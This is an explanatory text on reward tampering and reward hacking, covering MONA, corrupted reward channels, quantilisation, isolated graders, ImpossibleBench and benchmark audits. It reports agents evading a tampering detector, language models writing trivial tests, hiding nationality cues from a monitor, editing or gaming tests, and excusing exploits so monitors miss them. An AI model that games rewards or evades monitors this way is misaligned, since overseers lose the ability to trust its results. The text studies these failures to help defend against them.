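Much of the improvement came from approval and short-sightedness alone. Agents with only these two features no longer went looking for registers, though they still used any on their route. Decoupling reduced tampering further, and with policy gradients the rate matched that of the agent that had nothing to gain from the registers. That agent's 6% presumably reflects accidental collisions. The method gives an agent no reason to avoid such accidents, because the supervisor in these tests ignored tampering.

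Penalizing an agent when a detector flags tampering can teach the agent to evade the detector. The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the researchers checked it on a separate agent. But when they trained an agent against it, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results depend on an unusually good supervisor. Its approval came from a network that the researchers trained with access to the true rewards, and no person would know the value of every action so well. Each figure also averages only a few training runs. The comparison between coupled and decoupled feedback is still informative because both kinds of agent had the same supervisor.

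### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply short-sighted training to a wider class of reward hacks. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It targets hacks that take several steps, such as first disabling a sensor and then exploiting the gap. At each step i, training favours the action that maximises

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)

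Here r^I is the immediate reward, and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Training doesn't credit an action with the later rewards it makes possible. This removes every path in the causal diagram from the present action to a later reward that training counts. The agent still has a motive to influence its immediate reward and the overseer's present judgement.

Their camera experiment uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera pointed at the hole ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes in.

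The observed reward is 1 for each box, while the intended reward is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. Each step has a penalty of 0.01 and an episode lasts at most 50 steps, so these penalties total at most 0.5. An agent that maximises observed reward over the whole episode therefore always gains from the second box, despite the extra moves. Before step penalties, blocking the camera gives an observed return of 2 and an intended return of 0, while the intended solution gives 1 on both measures.

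The researchers trained neural networks with PPO, a standard policy gradient method. For the overseer's judgement, they calculated the value of each position to an agent that does the task as intended. Ordinary training produced agents that blocked the camera, and MONA produced agents that pushed in one box. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the rates from the results they released:

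| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA did more than keep the agent from trying to block the camera. They started training from a policy that always blocked it. MONA replaced this habit with the intended behaviour, so it must also have changed what training reinforces.

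They also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Longer horizons made camera-blocking more common. When they added random errors to the overseer's judgement, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even with large errors, at some horizons the agent performed well without hacking. The researchers could easily find such a horizon because they knew what the hack was and how many steps it took, but designers who don't know this would have to guess.

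The same pattern appeared with language models. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote a program and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivial tests. When asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests the researchers had kept back.

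In another test, the model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while their finances predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model exceeded 0.4 by describing applicants of one nationality more negatively. With MONA, it reached roughly 0.4 and its decisions did not depend on nationality.

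### What foresight costs

MONA gives up observed reward by design. In the camera experiment, the honest agent gets about half as much observed reward as the one that cheats, but it does better by the intended reward. Where the observed reward is accurate, however, MONA can reduce real performance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a mistake and later judged brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see why the move was good would not have approved it, so MONA would have had difficulty teaching it.

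How much performance MONA loses depends on how good the overseer is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the expected future reward under the best policy, MONA finds a policy that is best for the ordinary reward. If the approval reflects an expert's policy instead, MONA earns at least as much expected reward as the expert. They don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacks developers could still detect and correct. The attacks by AI agents in 2026 strengthened the case for accepting some loss of performance.

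Overseers might try to judge actions better by watching their results, but this can bring the hacking back. In the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, scored the copy's decision, and used that score in place of the overseer's judgement. The trained model again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the copy. The overseer therefore has to approve plans based on whether they look good in advance, and gives up some of the best evidence about whether they were good.

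Heath replaced the ideal overseer with a learned one. He trained simple classifiers to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking, and used the difference as approval. The best of these agents never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most settings only once. As he notes, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. The result is therefore little evidence of whether learned approval would be safe or useful after longer training.

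### A protected reward can still be wrong

An agent may have no motive to tamper with its reward and still do the wrong thing. Suppose the cleaning robot, which gets a reward of 1 for each piece of dirt it removes and no penalty for spills, judges all its plans by its present reward function. It won't rewrite the program, but it will still spill dirt, because spilling dirt and removing it again brings more reward under the present program than cleaning without spilling. Likewise, on a rocks-and-diamonds grid without a user, the TI-ignoring agent would leave every parameter tile alone and collect rocks for as long as it ran.

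Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs don't show how to specify a good reward function. Learning from people shifts this difficulty, because a direct learner needs a correct account of how people express what they want, and MONA needs an overseer who can tell whether a single step is good. In the programming test, a model could still write a program that contains only the expected answers. Because that takes one step, MONA doesn't discourage it unless the overseer or the immediate reward penalises it.

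The proofs also describe what a design rewards, but a trained network may have learned to pursue something else. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that a model will never attempt one. A model could have picked up the habit in earlier training, which may be why the models discussed earlier cheated in evaluations without any reward.

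## Designing environments where reward is hard to alter

Developers can control what a trained model is able to reach even when they can't be sure what it pursues. Without changing the agent, they can design its environment so that a false reward is hard to produce, or at least easy to notice. This requires some assumption about where rewards can go wrong, because without one no agent can tell a good result from a false reading.

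### A model of corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, add one part to the ordinary Markov decision process. Each state s has an intended reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C_s turns this into the observed reward:

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

The function can make the observed reward differ from the intended reward only in corrupt states. One example is a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits when the robot stands in the shower, so that the observed reward there is 1 whatever the intended reward is. The model records only the difference between the two rewards, so it treats bugs, misjudgements and deliberate tampering alike.

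Corruption is harder to deal with than noise. If a sensor reads too high as often as too low, an agent can get close to the true value by averaging many readings. But the shower gives a reading of 1 every time, so averaging doesn't remove the error.

Everitt and colleagues measure the damage by regret, which is how much less intended reward an agent gets than the best policy for that world. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any combination of intended rewards and corruption functions is possible, the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy.

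The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. If a state has an intended reward of 0.8 in one world, it has 0.2 in the other, and the corruption functions differ so that both worlds produce the same readings. An agent therefore behaves identically in both. Over 100 steps, its intended rewards in the two worlds add up to 100, so a policy that earns 80 in one world earns 20 in the other. Exploring longer doesn't help, because no reading distinguishes the worlds.

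### The kitchen and the shower

Even a strong assumption about how many readings are false may not be enough. Suppose the robot can stand in only two places, the kitchen and the shower, and the intended reward in each is either 0 or 1. The robot observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and it knows that at most one of the two readings is false.

| Intended reward in kitchen | Intended reward in shower | False readings this would need | Possible? |
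|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | Yes |
| 0 | 0 | Shower | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | Kitchen | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | Both | No |

The robot can rule out only the last case. It can't tell whether the shower is a good place to stand or has a broken sensor.

In this version the confusion does no harm, since the shower is at least as good as the kitchen in all three remaining cases. But suppose rewards can take values in between and the kitchen's reading is 0.9. If the shower's reading is false and its intended reward is 0, a robot that stays there loses 0.9 of intended reward at every step. It will still choose the shower if it treats false readings as rare and equally likely in either place.

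Everitt and colleagues prove a general result of this kind under conditions that favour the agent: it can go anywhere and stay there, high rewards are common, and as few as two states are corrupt. Even then, there are sets of worlds with n risky states in which the agent's average regret approaches 1 − 1/n per step, or 0.9 when n is 10. This holds for an agent that maximises observed reward. It also holds for one that uses its readings only as evidence about the intended reward, because it has nothing to check those readings against.

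### Several sources about each state

A robot that learns about the shower's reward only by standing in the shower can never detect that its sensor is wrong there. It could instead ask someone about the shower while it is in the kitchen. Suppose it gets one report in each place, and both reports give a reward of 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower. If at most one place produces false reports, at least one of the two reports must be true, and because they agree, both are true.

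Everitt and colleagues use the term decoupled feedback for setups where an agent can observe a state's reward from other states. This generalizes the idea behind decoupled approval, where an agent asks about one action while taking another. They prove that if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every intended reward as long as it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. When q = 1, three sources are enough because at least two of them will be correct and form a majority. Two sources are also enough if they agree, but if they disagree, the agent can't tell which is correct.

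The theorem guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but that time may be too long to be practical. The proof's upper bound on the expected time grows exponentially with the distance between states. For a 5 × 5 grid with four possible moves, the bound is about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps. The agent in the proof moves at random, so an agent that explores sensibly should need far fewer steps.

Sources also have to fail separately. If three reports travel over one cable, a single fault can corrupt all three, so they count as one source in the theorem. Everitt and colleagues think the condition is realistic for careful human evaluations in a laboratory that engineers have made safe, and for an agent that learns values from stories, which it can get from many places. They recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

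Separate measurements also make tampering harder. In the earlier example with ten pieces of dirt, the cleaning robot needed four steps to fetch a cloth, and covering the camera gave it a total reward of −40 over ten steps, compared with −45 for cleaning. If the program instead takes the median count from three cameras in different places, the robot has to cover two of them to change the median. If each cloth takes four steps to fetch and one to hang, the robot loses 10 at each of the first nine steps, for a total of −90, which is much worse than the −45 for cleaning.

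The extra cameras help less if covering them is easy. A robot with both cloths already in its hand could cover the two cameras in two steps and lose only 10.

### Learning from a supervisor's actions

Some researchers hoped to avoid the problem by having the agent infer its goal from a person's actions. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person who knows the intended reward acts alongside the agent, which treats the person's actions as evidence of that reward. Some argued that such an agent has no incentive to corrupt its evidence, but Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent settles in a corrupt state.

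A robot can be in room 1 or room 2. It can choose a room itself or let its supervisor decide, but the supervisor's choice has an effect only in room 2, where the supervisor can signal "go to room 1" or "stay". Whenever the robot leaves the decision to the supervisor in room 2, it sees the signal "stay", and half the time they end up in room 1. Two hypotheses explain this:

- The supervisor prefers room 1 and signals "go", which works half the time. The robot's perception is faulty in room 2, so it misreads the signal.
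- The supervisor prefers room 2 and signals "stay", which works half the time. The robot's perception is sound.

Both hypotheses predict exactly what the robot sees. If the robot thinks its perception is more likely to be working than faulty, it concludes that the supervisor prefers room 2 and stays there permanently. If its perception is actually faulty, staying there is the worst thing it could do.

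The supervisor does nothing in room 1 that reveals a preference, so the robot can't check its conclusion from there. As in the shower example, all its evidence about room 2 comes from room 2. Everitt and colleagues note that this example was harder to construct than the equivalent for ordinary reinforcement learning, so these agents may be less vulnerable. A supervisor who could comment on room 2 from room 1 would prevent this particular failure.

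### Choosing at random among good options

When no more sources of information about the reward are available, an agent can still limit the damage from misleading rewards if it doesn't always choose the state with the highest observed reward. Everitt and colleagues adapt a method called quantilisation, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least a threshold δ, picks one of them at random and stays there.

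This works when good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones. Suppose there are 1,000 states, at most one is corrupt, and rewards are spread evenly enough that at least a fraction 1 − δ of the states reach any threshold δ. The best threshold is

δ = 1 − √(q/|S|) = 1 − √(1/1000) ≈ 0.968

At least 32 states reach the reward threshold, so an agent that picks one of them at random has at most about a 3% chance of picking the corrupt one. Its expected intended reward is then at least 0.968 × 0.968, or about 0.94 per step. An agent that always picks the state with the highest observed reward could get an intended reward of 0.

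In the conference version of the paper, Everitt and colleagues tested this on a small grid. Goal tiles had an observed and intended reward of 0.9, empty tiles had 0.1, and one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and an intended reward of 0. The table gives averages per step over 100 runs.

| Agent | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, which favours high-valued actions but often takes others | 0.657 | 0.111 |
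| Quantilising, δ = 0.2 | 0.918 | 0.738 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.666 |
| Quantilising, δ = 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agents' intended reward varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 0.32 to 0.39. Such variation would be expected from an agent that picks a tile once and stays on it, because an unlucky pick lowers its intended reward for the whole run.

Not every kind of randomness helps. If most actions lead to the corrupt state, an agent that randomises over actions, such as the softmax agent, will usually end up there.

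The same difficulty arises when an agent chooses among whole plans. A coding agent that picked at random from a thousand programs that pass the tests would gain little if 900 of them used the same loophole in slightly different ways. Everitt and colleagues describe a version of the agent that spreads its choice over plans that earn their reward in different states, but it has to evaluate every fixed policy before choosing, and they say it is unsuitable for practical use.

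### Keeping the grader out of reach

For software agents, a grader on a separate machine can serve as the safe state. The agent works in its own workspace and submits a program. The environment copies only that program to a clean machine, adds the original tests, runs them and stores the score where the agent can't access it. Editing its own copy of the tests then doesn't change the agent's score.

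If the submitted program runs in the same process as the tests, it may be able to interfere with them. Engineers can run it separately and have another program compare its output with the right answers. This separation gives less protection as more of the agent's code runs near the grader.

The environment should also check results directly and not rely on the agent's account of them. A booking assistant that falsely reports buying a ticket gets no reward if its score depends on the airline's records. But the check has to cover more than the requested result. The agent that freed up disk space by deleting another team's file would have passed a check of free space alone. Comparing all the files before and after would have revealed the deletion.

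A second measurement can catch what the first one misses. For example, developers might combine the tests the agent can see with further tests on another machine and a code review by a person or another model. Two test suites in the agent's workspace are almost a single source of evidence, because the agent can use the same access to corrupt both.

Reviewing the agent's actions is another such measurement, but it works only if reviewers look at enough of them. NIST warns that spot checks may miss infrequent cheating and suggests using AI tools to read transcripts at scale. If an agent cheats in 10 of 1,000 runs and a reviewer reads 50 transcripts chosen at random, the reviewer has about a 60% chance of missing every case.

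### Tasks that an honest agent cannot pass

To compare defences, researchers need to know for certain when an agent has cheated. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, ensured this by making the tests impossible to pass honestly. They took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. In one variant, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the other, two tests require different results for the same input. They told the models to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so any pass means that the model violated the specification.

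One set of tasks contains 103 short programming problems, and the other contains 349 repairs to real software projects with many files. Models cheated much more on the repairs. On the variant with a single wrong answer, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the repairs and 2.9% of the short problems. Because the tasks have no honest solution and the models date from 2025, these figures don't estimate how often current models cheat on ordinary work.

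Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models then did worse on the original, fair tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on those tasks while preventing models from tampering with the tests. This helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which cheated mainly by editing tests. It did not prevent gaming, in which models wrote programs that recognised the tests and treated them differently.

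Instructions also mattered. The strictest ones told models to stop and explain if they found a flawed test, and not to adapt their code to pass it. Separately, Zhong and colleagues tried letting models end a task by flagging it for human attention. The table shows some of the effects on tasks with contradictory tests.

| Change | Model | Tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
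| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Short problems | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5 | Repairs | 66% | 54% |
| Stricter instructions | Claude Opus 4.1 | Repairs | 55% | 50% |
| Option to flag the task | GPT-5 | Repairs | 54% | 9% |
| Option to flag the task | o3 | Repairs | 49% | 12% |

Wording that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short problems reduced it only modestly on the repair tasks, so developers should test instructions on the kind of work the agent will do. On the repair tasks, the option to flag a task reduced cheating much more than the wording did for the two OpenAI models, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. Flagging gives the agent a legitimate way to stop when it can't complete a task, and lets it report a broken test without repairing it.

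Letting models submit repeatedly and see which tests failed raised their average rate of honest success on the original repair tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised their average rate of cheating on the contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Looking for exploits before training

Developers can also look for exploits in an environment themselves before an agent uses it. This is especially valuable before training, because training could reinforce an exploit that the agent finds by accident.

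In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the PhD student Hao Wang, showed that an agent could score highly on AI benchmarks without solving any of the tasks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the team built the agent to exploit the scoring systems of eight well-known benchmarks for AI agents. It got full or nearly full marks on six, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth. The researchers blamed a systemic failure to isolate the agents from the scoring.

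The researchers designed their agent to cheat, so its scores show how weak the environments were but don't show what models choose to do. A benchmark full of loopholes is worth repairing even though a model might not exploit them, because nobody can tell from the score alone whether it did.

The search for design flaws can be partly automated. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, a system that looks for flaws in a benchmark and repeatedly tries to fix them before any agent runs. It found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced ten working exploits. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) addresses the same problem in training environments, where an undetected flaw can do more harm than in a test.

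An audit that finds no flaws does little to show that an environment has none, because the auditor may have missed flaws that a more capable agent could find. Developers therefore have to repeat the audit with stronger models, and also whenever they change the environment.

### What the defences cost

Hidden tests can make a fair task ambiguous. Suppose a specification asks for an error when a name is missing, but a hidden test accepts only one particular error message. A correct program can fail, and the agent has no way to find out which message the test accepts. Buntz reports that OpenAI retired the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the source of the repair tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, after finding flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. The rate for the whole benchmark may be different.

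A reasonable compromise is to give the agent read-only access to some tests and hide others that check the same stated requirements on different inputs. The agent can then see what form the answers should take, but a program that contains only the visible answers will fail the hidden tests. Someone still has to check that the specification justifies every hidden test.

If developers reward an agent for flagging faulty tasks during training, it may also flag many that are merely hard. Suppose a pass earns 1, a failure earns 0 and a flag earns 0.3. An agent that maximises its reward will then flag every task it has less than a 30% chance of passing. Developers could avoid this by rewarding a flag only after a person confirms the fault, but checking would take that person's time.

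Monitors can miss cheating. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to spot cheating in transcripts, the models caught 86–89% of cases on short problems but only 42–65% on code repairs. In one case that a monitor missed, Claude Opus 4.1 had written code that contradicted the task and said this preserved compatibility with older versions. It isn't clear whether Opus meant to deceive or had misunderstood the task.

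If developers withhold reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, only the exploits it misses still earn reward. Suppose a model exploits a loophole 100 times during training, 50 times openly and 50 times with a plausible excuse. A monitor that catches 90% of the open exploits and 10% of the excused ones halves the number that earn reward, leaving 5 open and 45 excused. Training then rewards excused exploits nine times as often as open ones. The simulated agent similarly learned to move blocks a little at a time, staying below its detector's threshold.

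Closing the loophole avoids this, because neither kind of exploit then earns any reward. A monitor is most useful for finding loopholes to close. Developers who also penalize the agent for what the monitor flags should keep a second monitor out of training to measure what the first one misses.

### How far isolation can go

In their later paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward process will keep working as agents become more capable, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. They therefore prefer designs that remove the agent's motive to tamper. Isolation leaves that motive in place and depends on engineers having thought of every way around it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, apparently to understand a scorer, give more reason to doubt that isolation will keep working.

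Even imperfect isolation can remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. In the earlier illustration, where successful tampering yielded ten times as much reward as honest work, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and 20 steps of preparation gains from trying if its chance of success is above about 12%. If better isolation stretches the preparation to 100 steps, the chance has to exceed 27%, and the same isolation should also make success less likely. A more capable agent will need fewer steps and succeed more often, so isolation will gradually become less effective as agents improve.

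Isolation also works against agents that have no plan to tamper with their reward. A model that edits test files out of habit, or finds an exploit by trial and error, doesn't search for a way around a separate grading machine. Many of the failures seen so far required only write access to the wrong file. Developers can remove that access today, whereas designs that remove the motive to tamper either rest on assumptions that real systems may not meet or have had little testing outside small experiments.

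A judge who is also the user is the hardest to isolate. An assistant has to talk to the person it serves, and anything it says may change that person's rating. Developers can ask someone who took no part in the conversation to judge it, but that person still reads a transcript half written by the assistant. Developers can also check facts that the assistant doesn't control, such as whether the ticket exists, but there may be no such fact to check when the assistant gives advice about what a person should want.
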